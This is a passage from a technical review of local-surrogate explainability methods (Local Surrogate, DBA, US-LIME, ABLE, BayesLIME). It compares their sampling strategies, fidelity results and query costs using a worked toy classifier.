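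2. If any point belongs to the other class, halve $\eta$ and start again, so that the search begins inside the nearest boundary.
3. Once the ball contains only the instance's class, draw $n$ points in a thin shell further out, and keep moving outwards in steps of $\eta$ until a point of the other class appears.
4. Take the closest point of the other class as the new centre.
5. Draw $N$ points uniformly in a ball of radius $r$ around that centre, query them, and fit a linear surrogate in which every sample has the same weight.

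(As printed, step 3 skips the shell between $\eta$ and $2\eta$. If step 2 has halved the radius, that is exactly where the nearest point of the other class lies, so the code presumably includes it.)

For the toy classifier, the search ends close to (1.5, 0), where the slope is 0.5, compared with 0.09 at the instance. A linear model fitted to the probabilities in a ball of radius 0.3 has a coefficient of 0.49 for $u_1$ and zero for $u_2$. LIME, sampling around the instance with its default kernel, gave 0.14 and zero. Both methods identify the right feature, but Local Surrogate's estimate of its effect is more than three times LIME's.

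The published algorithm appears to fit class labels rather than probabilities. If so, only the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients describe the black box, because their absolute sizes depend on the sampling radius $r$. In the toy example, a least-squares line through labels of 0 and 1 would have a slope of $0.85/r$, which is 2.8 for a radius of 0.3 and 0.85 for a radius of 1.

### The fidelity scores

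Laugel and colleagues compared Local Surrogate with LIME at its default kernel width and with LIME-K, a version with a smaller width that they tuned for each dataset. They used half-moons and four public datasets on breast cancer, credit-card default, tennis matches and the popularity of online news. The black box for each was a random forest of 200 trees. Local Surrogate always used a sampling radius of 0.3.

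To measure local fidelity, they drew test points uniformly in a ball around the instance and calculated the AUC of the surrogate against the black box's classes. They expressed the radius of this ball as a share of the distance from the instance to the furthest point in the dataset. The average scores over the test sets were:

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
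| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The table's caption gives a test radius of 0.05 for every row, while the text gives 0.2 for half-moons and 0.05 for the others. The paper also claims gains of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range holds only for the default version, and the gains over LIME-K are 0.01 to 0.15. On half-moons, the dataset that motivated the method, tuning LIME's kernel removed almost all of Local Surrogate's advantage.

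Local Surrogate has a substantial advantage on the other four datasets, but LIME-K is a weak baseline. It still samples across the whole dataset and relies on the kernel alone for locality, and *s-LIME* (2022) reports that small kernel widths can produce unfaithful or even empty explanations. LIME-K also did worse than untuned LIME on tennis, so its tuning cannot have been thorough. A fairer baseline would have drawn all its samples close to the instance, as GLIME later did.

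AUC also favours a surrogate that follows the boundary, because it depends only on how the surrogate ranks the test points. For a linear surrogate scored on its continuous output, only the direction of the coefficients affects that ranking. In the toy example, coefficients of 0.14 and 0.49 for $u_1$ would both give an AUC of 1. The scores are evidence that Local Surrogate finds the direction of the boundary better than LIME does, but they don't measure how well it reproduces the probabilities near the instance.

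AUC is also undefined if all the test points have the same class. If the furthest point in the toy data were five units away, a radius of 0.05 times that distance would be 0.25 units, far short of the boundary at 1.5. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small to reach the boundary, but they don't report how often this happened or how they scored those instances. If they excluded them, the averages cover only instances near the boundary, where it matters least which of the two points the samples surround.

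### Explaining the decision or the prediction

The main argument for centring the samples on the decision boundary is that people are affected by the classifier's decisions. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, give the example of a person refused a mortgage. This person wants to know what would have changed the bank's answer, so it is of little use to learn that a better credit score would have cut the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61. They add that classifiers are usually trained for accuracy, so their probabilities are often poorly calibrated and less worth explaining than the boundary.

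Their own method, DBA, also samples around a nearby boundary point. They compared it with LIME on data from 303 heart patients, using a support vector machine with 85% test accuracy. For one patient, the two explanations mostly agreed, but a higher number of major vessels strongly raised the predicted risk in DBA's explanation and strongly lowered it in LIME's. Changing the patient's features in DBA's direction also reached the boundary sooner than changing them in LIME's. However, LIME's samples came from a distribution around the data mean, as in the half-moons demonstration, so the disagreement may be due as much to wide sampling as to the difference between sampling around the instance and sampling around the boundary.

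The average distance to the boundary was also shorter along DBA's direction than along LIME's. The difference was large on a heart-arrhythmia dataset (1.03 units against 2.92) and small on the heart-patient dataset (1.18 against 1.30). DBA had an advantage because it tunes its sampling radius to minimise this distance. Vlassopoulos and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since LIME was built to approximate probabilities around the instance.

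Because Local Surrogate samples around the boundary, its explanation may describe a place far from the instance. In the toy example, the surrogate fitted around (1.5, 0) implies that raising $u_1$ by 0.5 raises the probability by about 0.25, but the true increase from the instance is 0.07. At the instance, the surrogate predicts a probability of −0.24, where the black box returns 0.05. The original complaint about LIME can also apply to Local Surrogate. If $u_2$ moved the probability between 0.02 and 0.08 near the instance but had no effect around $u_1=1.5$, Local Surrogate would give it a coefficient of zero and hide a feature that matters locally.

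The two explanations will be similar for an applicant just below the threshold, but they answer different questions for one as far away as the toy instance, so a reader should at least know how far the sampling centre is from the instance. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) contrast the needs of a refused customer, who may want a comparison with accepted customers, and a regulator looking for discrimination. They argue that the need a method serves is rarely stated, so explanations from different methods are generally not comparable.

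A single boundary point can also be unrepresentative of the rest of the boundary. If a loan applicant could be approved with either a higher income or a smaller loan, Local Surrogate would show only the nearer route. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) proposes explaining a classifier by the direction perpendicular to its nearest boundary, but gives as the main limitation that this captures only one segment of the decision surface. To address this, it combines the model's gradients along the line from the input to that boundary.

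The nearest segment may even be an artefact of training. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) looked for pockets of the other class that can't be reached from any correctly classified training example in that class without leaving the class. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of test instances had such a pocket nearby. They then tested Growing Spheres on instances where unconnected points made up at least a quarter of the nearby points of the other class. The point it returned was connected to training data in 63% of cases on the iris flower dataset and 94% on recidivism data. In the remaining cases, Local Surrogate would centre its samples on an artefact. The explanation would still describe the classifier accurately, which is all Growing Spheres was meant to do, but it would be poor advice for an applicant.

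### The cost of the search

Finding the boundary can take far more queries than fitting the surrogate. In their 2017 experiments, Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell and moved outwards in steps of 0.001. At those settings, reaching the boundary in the toy example would take about 1,500 shells and 15 million queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Steps of 0.1 with 100 points each would need about 1,600 queries but would locate the boundary less exactly.

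Coarse settings stop working as the number of features grows. Suppose a flat boundary lies 1.5 units away and the search has reached a distance of 1.6. With two features, about one in nine points at that distance is beyond the boundary. With ten features, about one in 100,000 is. A search with few points per shell will therefore go well past the boundary before it finds a point on the other side, and that point will probably lie off to one side of the nearest boundary point.

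Vlassopoulos and colleagues avoid this by using the training data. DBA selects the nearest training points of the other class, 500 or 1,000 of them in most experiments, and repeatedly halves the line between each one and the instance to find where the class changes. On a line three units long, 12 queries locate the crossing to within 0.001, so 500 lines take about 6,000 queries regardless of the number of features. Unlike Growing Spheres, the method needs training data, and it can find the boundary only where one of those lines crosses it.

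They also object that sampling densely in a sphere, as Local Surrogate does in step 5, is infeasible with more than a very small number of features. This seems too strong for the fit itself, because estimating a linear surrogate's coefficients doesn't require filling the sphere with samples. The objection is stronger for the search for the nearest boundary point, or for a boundary so curved that its shape has to be mapped.

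### Choosing the radius

The radius $r$ plays the role of LIME's kernel width. In the toy example, fitting the probabilities gives a coefficient of 0.49 for $r=0.3$, 0.43 for $r=1$ and 0.38 for $r=1.5$, the radius at which the ball just reaches the instance. A large ball can also include several stretches of a curved boundary, so that the surrogate averages over them, which Local Surrogate was meant to prevent.

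A very small ball works poorly for the random forests used in the experiments. A forest's output is constant except where it jumps at a split on a single feature, so its decision boundary consists of short segments parallel to the axes. If the ball is smaller than these segments, the surrogate can attribute the prediction entirely to one feature just because the ball's centre lies on a segment created by a split on that feature.

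Laugel and colleagues give no rule for choosing $r$ and list easier ways to set it as future work. DBA makes the radius proportional to the distance between the instance and the boundary, then selects the multiplier from a grid. Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer to show the user explanations over a range of radii, because they doubt there is one right level of locality. A coefficient is then easier to trust if its sign stays the same across the range.

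### Models without a boundary

A regression model predicts a number, so the search has no change of class to find. Researchers using regression data have usually turned the task into classification. Vlassopoulos and colleagues predicted whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, has more than ten rings, and Poyiadzi and colleagues split a measure of diabetes at its median. Both groups trained a classifier on the new labels, so neither explained a regression model.

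To apply Local Surrogate to a regression model, a user could set a threshold on its output and treat the two sides as classes. The explanation would then depend on the threshold. If the toy function were a risk score with a threshold of 0.5, the samples would surround $u_1=1.5$, where the slope is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, they would surround $u_1=0.81$, where the slope is 0.32. A bank that rejects applicants above a fixed score already has a natural threshold, but any threshold chosen for a model that predicts house prices would be arbitrary.

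## US-LIME and ABLE: securing samples on both sides of the boundary

Local Surrogate searches for the decision boundary and then samples around one point on it. US-LIME instead generates a large pool of random perturbations and keeps those near both the boundary and the instance. ABLE starts from points next to the instance and pushes each one across the boundary and back, so every starting point yields one sample on each side.

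### Filtering a random pool

In *US-LIME*, Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan (2024) aimed to improve LIME's fidelity on tabular data without making its explanations less stable. According to Knab and colleagues, the method generates its samples in advance and then concentrates on those near the decision boundary. *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) describes a two-step filter that selects samples for closeness to the boundary and to the instance. Chugh and colleagues say that the filter measures closeness to the boundary by class ambiguity. None of these later descriptions gives the thresholds or the order of the two steps, although both affect the result.

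With two classes, class ambiguity can take the form

$$a(z)=1-\lvert 2f(z)-1\rvert$$

which is 1 at a tie and 0 when the black box is certain. Other common measures, such as entropy, rank the samples in the same order.

Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan report that US-LIME has higher fidelity than LIME and three of its variants, Local Surrogate, S-LIME and BayLIME. They also report that it runs faster than all of these except LIME, and that its fidelity doesn't depend on the kernel width.

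### Which samples survive in the toy example

Suppose the pool contains 5,000 samples from $N(0,I)$ around the toy instance, and the filter cuts it to 500 and then to 100. These thresholds are invented for illustration.

If the filter first keeps the 500 samples closest to the instance, they all lie within 0.46 of it. The 100 most ambiguous of these have probabilities between about 0.07 and 0.11, so the black box confidently classifies them all as negative.

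If the filter selects by ambiguity first instead, the 500 samples it keeps lie in a strip between $u_1=1.13$ and $1.87$, and 36% of them are on the positive side. But the next step keeps only the 100 closest to the instance, all within 1.39 of it. The nearest point on the boundary is 1.5 away, so none of these samples is positive either. About 160 samples in the strip lie within 1.5 of the instance, so keeping that many or fewer in the final step leaves a single class.

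| Filter | Range of $u_1$ | Positive side | Coefficient of $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 500, then most ambiguous 100 | 0.23 to 0.46 | none | 0.16 |
| Most ambiguous 500, then closest 100 | 1.13 to 1.39 | none | 0.46 |
| Most ambiguous 500, then closest 250 | 1.13 to 1.66 | 13% | 0.48 |

The last column gives the coefficient of a line fitted to the probabilities. Reversing the order of the steps nearly triples this coefficient, because it moves the samples from the flat part of the curve to the steep part. So a filter for closeness and ambiguity does not by itself guarantee samples on both sides of the boundary. US-LIME can still estimate a slope from samples on one side, because it has the probabilities.

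A simple fix would be to apply the distance step to each class separately. The pool contains about 330 positive samples, and the 50 closest lie within 1.71 of the instance. Keeping those and the 50 closest negatives from the strip would give a balanced set without any new queries. This works only if enough of the pool lies across the boundary. If the boundary were three units away, only about seven of the 5,000 samples would be positive.

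A fixed threshold on the probabilities can leave too few samples when the black box is steep. Keeping every sample with $f$ between 0.32 and 0.68 retains 500 samples here, but would retain only about 50 if the black box were ten times as steep. Keeping a fixed number of samples avoids this, as long as the black box doesn't round its probabilities to 0 and 1.

The toy filter also suggests why fidelity might not depend on the kernel width. When the filter selects for ambiguity first, the 100 samples it keeps are all between 1.13 and 1.39 from the instance, and the default kernel gives them weights between 0.43 and 0.57. Changing such similar weights has little effect on the fit. The drawback is that the pool and the thresholds, rather than the kernel, then control how local the explanation is.

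### The cost of discarded samples

A program can calculate a sample's distance from the instance without querying the black box, but not its ambiguity. In the toy example, producing 100 samples for the fit therefore takes 5,000 queries if the program starts with ambiguity and 500 if it starts with distance.

Published comparisons don't make clear whether they count these extra queries. Chugh and colleagues allow each method up to 500 samples but don't say whether US-LIME's total includes the samples it discards. In their test at 500 samples, US-LIME took about fifteen times as long as LIME, possibly because it queried a larger, uncounted pool or because its implementation was slower. A fair comparison would give LIME as many queries as US-LIME uses for its whole pool.

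### Class ambiguity and the surrogate's uncertainty

The "US" in US-LIME stands for uncertainty sampling, a standard active learning technique that US-LIME modifies. In the standard procedure, described in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019), a classifier under training scores every unlabelled example by how uncertain its own prediction is, an expert labels the highest-scoring example, and the classifier trains again with the new label. The scores therefore change as the classifier learns.

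US-LIME fits a surrogate but takes its uncertainty scores from the black box, so more queries don't change them. The scores also don't measure noise in the black box's answers, because a deterministic black box that returns 0.5 for a sample will return 0.5 every time. That probability may reflect noise in the black box's training data, but this noise doesn't affect how well the surrogate is known.

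Suppose a program has fitted a linear surrogate to 40 queries in the toy example, ten at each of the points $(1,\pm0.5)$ and $(2,\pm0.5)$, with equal weights and no penalty. If the errors around the line have constant variance, the variance of the surrogate's fitted value at a point $u$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{40}+\frac{(u_1-1.5)^2}{10}+\frac{u_2^2}{10}$$

The surrogate's variance is lowest at (1.5, 0), on the boundary, where it is 0.025. At the instance it is 0.25, ten times as high, even though the black box is confident there. At (1.5, 3), also on the boundary, it is 0.925, which is 37 times the variance at (1.5, 0), yet class ambiguity gives both points the same top score. The variance depends only on where the earlier queries were and on the size of the errors, not on the black box's probabilities.

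Ambiguity is still a sensible way to find the boundary, but it doesn't indicate which part of the surrogate needs more data. A filter that keeps choosing points near (1.5, 0) will soon add samples where the surrogate is already most certain.

### Class balance far from the boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that random and heuristic sampling both leave the classes unbalanced when the instance is far from the boundary. If every sample belongs to one class, many surrogates agree with the black box on all of them, including some whose boundary runs in the wrong direction. For example, every label is negative in a ball of radius 0.2 around the toy instance. A surrogate with its boundary at $u_2=1.5$ would match all these labels even though its predictions depend only on the irrelevant feature.

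The argument is convincing for class labels but weaker for probabilities. In the toy example, only 6.7% of LIME's samples are positive, and its fit with unlimited samples still gives $u_2$ a coefficient of zero.

Other methods check the balance directly. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) calculates the share of LIME's samples that the model puts in the positive class. If the share is 0.1 or less, the program draws a new set twice as large and alters at least one more feature in each sample. As printed, the check passes a set in which every sample is positive. Starting from 300 samples, three failures in a row bring the total to 4,500 queries. The toy example would fail the check, and the remedy would not help, since LIME already alters both features and doubling the sample leaves the share at 6.7%. EXPLAN, by Rasouli and Yu, generates and selects its data, balances it, and then fits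 a rule-based model.

### How ABLE constructs its pairs

ABLE stands for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation. It relies on adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for a small change to an input that alters the predicted class. Security researchers use them to find weaknesses in a model, but the altered input also shows where the boundary is. For two classes, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector $v$ from $N(0,I)$ for each of $n$ neighbours. If it is longer than a radius $r$, shorten it to length $r$. Add it to the instance and record the class that the black box gives the resulting neighbour.
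2. Attack each neighbour until its class changes. If the attack fails, raise the limit on the size of the change, for example by 0.1, and try again. Call the resulting point $A$.
3. Attack $A$ until the class changes back. Call this point $A'$. The pair $A$ and $A'$ now brackets the boundary.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the class labels of all the pairs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

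With more than two classes, the attack on $A$ has to target the neighbour's original class, since it might otherwise end in a third class. The surrogate becomes a logistic model with a set of coefficients for each class.

In the experiments, $r$ is 0.2, much less than the length of a typical noise vector. Even with two features, 98% of the vectors are shortened, and the share is higher with more features. Almost all the neighbours therefore lie on the surface of a small sphere around the instance.

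In the toy example, the neighbours have $u_1$ between −0.2 and 0.2, and an attack that makes the smallest possible change moves them to $u_1=1.5$. Their $u_2$ hardly changes, so the pairs cover a piece of the boundary about 0.4 long, with half the samples on each side, whereas the hypothetical 100 samples kept by US-LIME were all on one side.

A cruder attack leaves the two points in each pair farther apart. FGSM (the Fast Gradient Sign Method) takes a single step in a direction given by the model's gradient. If its size limit starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 after each failure, $A$ is between 1.5 and 1.6. If the return attack also starts at 0.3, $A'$ is between 1.2 and 1.3. A surrogate fitted to these pairs would put its boundary near 1.4.

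FGSM in its usual form also applies the same size of change to every feature that affects the output, however small the effect, so the two points of a pair can differ as much in a minor feature as in a major one. With many features and neighbours packed so closely together, the samples may vary too little in other ways to stop the surrogate from overrating minor features.

When a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, as in the toy example, only the direction of the coefficients fitted to labels is informative, whichever attack is used. Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution in this case, because a steeper curve always fits better. A penalty or early stopping therefore determines the size of the coefficients. The same is true of Local Surrogate's fit to labels.

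Khadka and colleagues say they are the first to fit a local model to adversarial pairs, though *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) had already used such pairs for a different purpose. It attacks training points to get pairs on opposite sides of the boundary, then repeatedly halves the segment between each pair to find the crossing, as DBA does. A program can do this once after training and store the boundary points for later explanations. ABLE runs new attacks for every instance it explains, but it needs no training data.

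### The experiments with ABLE

Khadka and colleagues used six public datasets, on credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, car evaluation and forest cover. They trained three types of neural network on each, 18 models in total, and explained 100 test instances per dataset with ten random seeds. They built ABLE with four attacks. Three use the model's gradients: FGSM, PGD (FGSM with repeated steps) and a variant of DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The fourth, HopSkipJump, uses only queries to the model.

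The baselines were LIME, GLIME, US-LIME and CALIME, which learns causal relations between features from a reference dataset and generates samples that respect them. The average scores over the 18 models were:

| Method | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Stability (top-5 Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE, DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE, FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 |
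| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| US-LIME | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |

At least one of ABLE's four versions had the highest fidelity on 16 of the 18 models, but ABLE had four attempts at each model. The PGD version alone beat every baseline on 15 models, and the HopSkipJump version did so on 12. The HopSkipJump result matters most for a true black box, where a program can only query the model and has no access to its gradients.

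The fidelity scores also come from different test sets. Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on held-out neighbours close to the instance, but tested each baseline on samples from its own neighbourhood. LIME therefore had to reproduce the model over a much wider region. Khadka and colleagues also chose ABLE's radius and number of neighbours to give high fidelity on the same datasets, and report no similar tuning for the baselines.

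ABLE's high scores are surprising because its surrogate learns from labels at the boundary, while the test uses probabilities near the instance. On neighbours 0.2 from the instance, a toy surrogate with the correct boundary but twice the correct steepness would have an $R^2$ of about −13, because it predicts probabilities near zero where $f$ is about 0.05 and barely varies. An average of 0.9 would be easier to explain if the calculation pooled points from many instances. Most of the variation would then be between confident negatives and confident positives, so predicting the right class would be enough for a high score. The printed formula sums over test instances, which is consistent with pooling but doesn't confirm it.

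These results, from researchers who did not develop US-LIME, give little support to the claim that it has higher fidelity. Its average is only 0.014 above LIME's, and it outperforms LIME on just 8 of the 18 models. It does better on all three car-evaluation models and worse on all three breast-cancer models. The differing test neighbourhoods complicate this comparison too.

The stability test adds a little noise to the instance and compares the top five features before and after. ABLE scores best on eight models and ties for best on four. Khadka and colleagues say that all four versions of ABLE beat GLIME on average, but the HopSkipJump version's average of 0.901 is slightly below GLIME's 0.903. The car-evaluation data have only six features, so two random sets of five would score 0.72 on average.

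ABLE with FGSM needs more than the 300 queries that Khadka and colleagues compare with the 5,000 samples typical of LIME and GLIME. Their figure counts only the points in the final fit, two for each of 150 neighbours. Finding the neighbours' own classes takes another 150 queries, even if every attack succeeds on the first attempt, and the attacks also need gradients. For an instance far from the boundary, failed attempts add more queries. In the toy example, with the limits assumed above, each neighbour would need about 13 attempts to cross, or roughly 2,000 queries in all.

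The ABLE paper reports that the HopSkipJump version takes 2.1 to 4.1 seconds per explanation, against 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME, but it gives no query count. It is therefore unknown how much of a fixed query budget this version would use, although anyone with only query access to the model would have to rely on it.

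## BayesLIME: querying where the surrogate's prediction is least certain

BayesLIME is a Bayesian version of LIME that gives each coefficient a range of plausible values. Slack and colleagues use those ranges to estimate how many queries an explanation needs, and a related measure of uncertainty to choose which perturbations to query. The method scores candidates by the surrogate's uncertainty, whereas US-LIME scores them by the black box's class ambiguity.

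### A distribution over the coefficients

The model treats each answer from the black box as a linear prediction plus an error:

$$f(z)=\beta^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ includes a leading 1 for the intercept, and the error variance allows for a larger misfit further from the instance.

Before any queries, Slack and colleagues give the unknowns the prior distributions

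$$\beta\mid\sigma^2\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2)$$

The first prior centres every coefficient on zero. The second is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which acts like $n_0$ earlier observations with error variance $\sigma_0^2$, so when $n_0$ is small, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ depends mostly on the data.

After $n$ queries, the coefficients follow a normal distribution for any given $\sigma^2$, with mean $\hat\beta$ and covariance $\sigma^2V$:

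$$V=(Z^{\top}WZ+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\beta=VZ^{\top}Wy$$

The matrix $V$ is the posterior covariance up to the noise scale. The data estimate that scale mainly through

$$s^2=\frac1n\Bigl[(y-Z\hat\beta)^{\top}W(y-Z\hat\beta)+\hat\beta^{\top}\hat\beta\Bigr]$$

which is the average weighted squared error plus a small term from the prior. With a negligible $n_0$, the 95% credible interval for coefficient $j$ is roughly $\hat\beta_j\pm1.96\sqrt{s^2V_{jj}}$. According to the model, the coefficient lies inside this interval with 95% probability. Replacing LIME's kernel with the weights from KernelSHAP gives BayesSHAP, which puts intervals around estimated Shapley values.

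The formula for $\hat\beta$ is ridge regression with a penalty of 1, which is LIME's default. BayesLIME and LIME therefore produce the same coefficients from the same samples, apart from small differences in how they treat the intercept. BayesLIME adds the intervals and ways to use them.

### What the intervals cover

For the toy classifier, 100 random queries from $N(0,I)$ typically give an interval of about 0.12 to 0.15 for the coefficient of $u_1$. (The toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.) That interval contains LIME's explanation target of 0.14 but not the slope at the instance, 0.09. More queries would narrow the interval around 0.14, leaving 0.09 further outside it.

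The distinction matters because two tests of the intervals appear to disagree. Slack and colleagues built 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the coefficients from 10,000. They found both BayesLIME and BayesSHAP well calibrated, with coverage close to the nominal 95%. This test measures precision, because the reference coefficients come from the same surrogate fitted to more data.

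*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) compared intervals with the black box's true gradient or its change over a small step. The black box was a known function with two continuous and two categorical features, chosen to be hard to approximate. BayesLIME's coverage stayed below 0.8 unless the intervals were impractically wide. The test used a fixed set of inputs and outputs instead of new queries near the instance, and Ahn and colleagues say the comparison is not perfectly like for like.

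They attribute the problem to misspecification, because a parametric interval assumes that the surrogate has the right form and that the only error is random noise. Instead, they take the data points nearest the instance, fit a polynomial to many random subsets of them, and compute the interval from the spread of the results. This performed better in their simulation, but resampling can't reveal a bias that every subset shares.

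Misspecification can also affect how often intervals contain the surrogate's own target. In the toy example, the straight line fits worst at distant points, which also have the most leverage on its slope, so the coefficient varies across reruns about 1.3 times as much as the model implies. With many queries, nominal 95% intervals would contain 0.14 only about 87% of the time.

These intervals leave out another kind of uncertainty. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. Because the decision boundary near them is jagged, cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other. Each explanation could have a narrow interval and still be a poor guide to the other patient. The paper proposes a Gaussian process that combines BayesLIME's variance with a measure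 of how complicated the nearby boundary is.

### Estimating how many queries remain

LIME leaves the user to guess a sample size. Slack and colleagues instead start with $S$ seed perturbations and estimate how many more a chosen interval width requires:

$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,(h/q)^2}-S$$

Here $s_S^2$ is the weighted error measured on the seeds, $\bar\pi_S$ is their average weight, $h$ is the desired half-width of the interval, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The factor 4 applies when each feature is switched on or off with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1/4. Its coefficient then has a variance of about $4s^2/(n\bar\pi)$ after $n$ samples. Setting that equal to $(h/q)^2$ and solving for $n$ gives the total.

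Suppose 200 seed perturbations have a weighted error of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.5. An interval of ±0.02 needs about 770 perturbations in total, so about 570 more after the seeds. An interval of ±0.01 needs about 3,070 in total, because halving the width quadruples the number required. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the error is estimated from the seeds, and on later samples having similar weights. Any selection rule that favours distant or nearby points violates the second assumption.

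The estimate shows when to stop querying the model, which neither LIME nor GLIME does. It doesn't show which queries would reach that point soonest.

### Focused sampling

For that, Slack and colleagues propose focused sampling, which scores a candidate $z$ by the variance of the surrogate's prediction there:

$$\operatorname{var}\bigl(\hat y(z)\bigr)\ \propto\ \bigl(1+z^{\top}Vz\bigr)\,s^2$$

The 1 represents the misfit that would remain even if the coefficients were known. The term $z^{\top}Vz$ represents the uncertainty in the prediction that comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, and it is large when $z$ lies in a direction that earlier queries covered poorly. Multiplying by $s^2$ puts both in squared units of the black box's output.

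The procedure works as follows:

1. Generate $S$ seed perturbations at random, query them and fit the surrogate.
2. Generate a candidate pool of $A$ perturbations without querying them.
3. Calculate the predictive variance of every candidate.
4. Draw a batch of $B$ candidates with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\operatorname{var}(\hat y(z))/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature.
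5. Query the batch, refit the surrogate, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

The batch size $B$ determines how often the program recalculates $V$. With batches of one, each choice takes account of all earlier queries. Larger batches require fewer refits, but the program scores all candidates in a batch with the same $V$, so two of them may provide nearly the same information. Chugh and colleagues used 10 seeds, batches of 10 and pools of 1,000 in their experiments. With these settings, a budget of 500 queries takes 49 rounds. The program can score 49,000 candidates while querying only 490 of them because it calculates the scores without using the black box.

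The score works as intended for the two candidates compared in the first section, where the only queries so far are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The entry of $V$ is 1 for the coefficient of $u_2$ and 0.44 for that of $u_1$, so the candidate (0, 1.5) scores $3.69s^2$ and (1.5, 0) scores $2.42s^2$.

### Why the answers do not change the ranking

$V$ depends only on the positions and weights of the queries, not on the black box's answers. The answers affect the score through $s^2$, but $s^2$ is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change their order. In the example, (0, 1.5) would still rank above (1.5, 0) even if the two answers had been completely different.

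If a program always chose the top candidate, it could plan the whole sequence of queries in advance, and the sequence would be the same for every black box. The random draw in step 4 makes the queries depend slightly on the black box, since a larger $s^2$ exaggerates the differences between scores and makes the top candidates more likely to be drawn. But focused sampling cannot detect that the black box is flat on one side of the instance and steep on the other, and it does not direct queries toward the decision boundary.

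This follows from using a linear surrogate with normally distributed errors. The assumption is convenient, but a straight line's errors in fitting a curved black-box function have a pattern that the score does not reflect.

### The candidate's missing weight

Chugh and colleagues point out that the kernel weights the queries already made but is not used to score new candidates. A candidate far from the instance can therefore be chosen for its high predictive variance and then receive almost no weight in the fit.

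In the toy example, drawing the seeds at random from $N(0,I)$ makes $V$ roughly proportional to the identity for the two slopes. The score therefore increases with the squared distance from the instance, and the furthest candidate always ranks first. Among 1,000 draws from $N(0,I)$, the furthest is typically about 3.7 units away, where its weight in the fit is about 0.002.

A distant query has almost no weight, so it hardly changes $V$, and distant candidates still have the highest scores in the next round. Suppose a program makes 100 random queries and then 400 more, each time choosing the furthest of 1,000 candidates. The entries of $V$ for the two slopes would be about four times as large as after 500 random queries. The credible intervals would barely show this, because $s^2$ is an average over all queries, and the 400 with almost no weight make the surrogate appear to fit much better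 than it does.

Randomised selection reduces the problem, but how much depends on the temperature $\tau$. After 100 random queries in the toy example, the scores of the furthest candidate and one at the instance differ by only about 0.0012. At $\tau=1$, the draw would therefore be practically uniform, and focused sampling would amount to random sampling. At $\tau=0.001$, the chosen samples would resemble draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, which does little harm but brings little benefit. At $\tau=0.0001$, the program would mostly choose the few furthest candidates in the pool. The right temperature depends on the scale of the black box's output and on how far $V$ has already shrunk.

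Whether focused sampling favours distant points also depends on how the features are coded. With LIME's quartile bins, a random sample shares the instance's bin for a given feature only about a quarter of the time, so sharing the bin is more informative than not sharing it. After a large random seed set, and ignoring the kernel weights, a feature in the instance's bin adds nine times as much to $z^{\top}Vz$ as a feature in another bin, so the highest-scoring candidates are the ones closest to the instance. For an image whose patches are kept or hidden with equal probability, both states add the same amount, so distance initially makes no difference. Any preference for nearby points is therefore a side effect of the coding.

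An inconsistency in the score's derivation hides part of the problem. Slack and colleagues give the candidate an error variance of $\sigma^2$, although their model implies $\sigma^2/\pi(z)$. Using the latter would change the 1 in the score to $1/\pi(z)$, which is about 460 for the furthest toy candidate, and would favour distant points even more. Making the predictive variance consistent with the model therefore wouldn't fix the problem by itself. The total variance is the wrong quantity to maximise when much of it is misfit that a query won't remove. EAGLE, a later method, multiplies $z^{\top}Vz$ by the candidate's weight instead.

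Slack and colleagues report that focused sampling converges faster than random sampling. But Chugh and colleagues found that after 500 queries, BayesLIME and BayLIME had shrunk the volume of the posterior covariance about equally, and roughly two-thirds as far as EAGLE. BayLIME samples at random, so focused sampling appears to have gained little on this measure. The measure depends only on $V$, which focused sampling should improve, but the result may depend on the temperature Chugh and colleagues used.

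### Stability and BayLIME's priors

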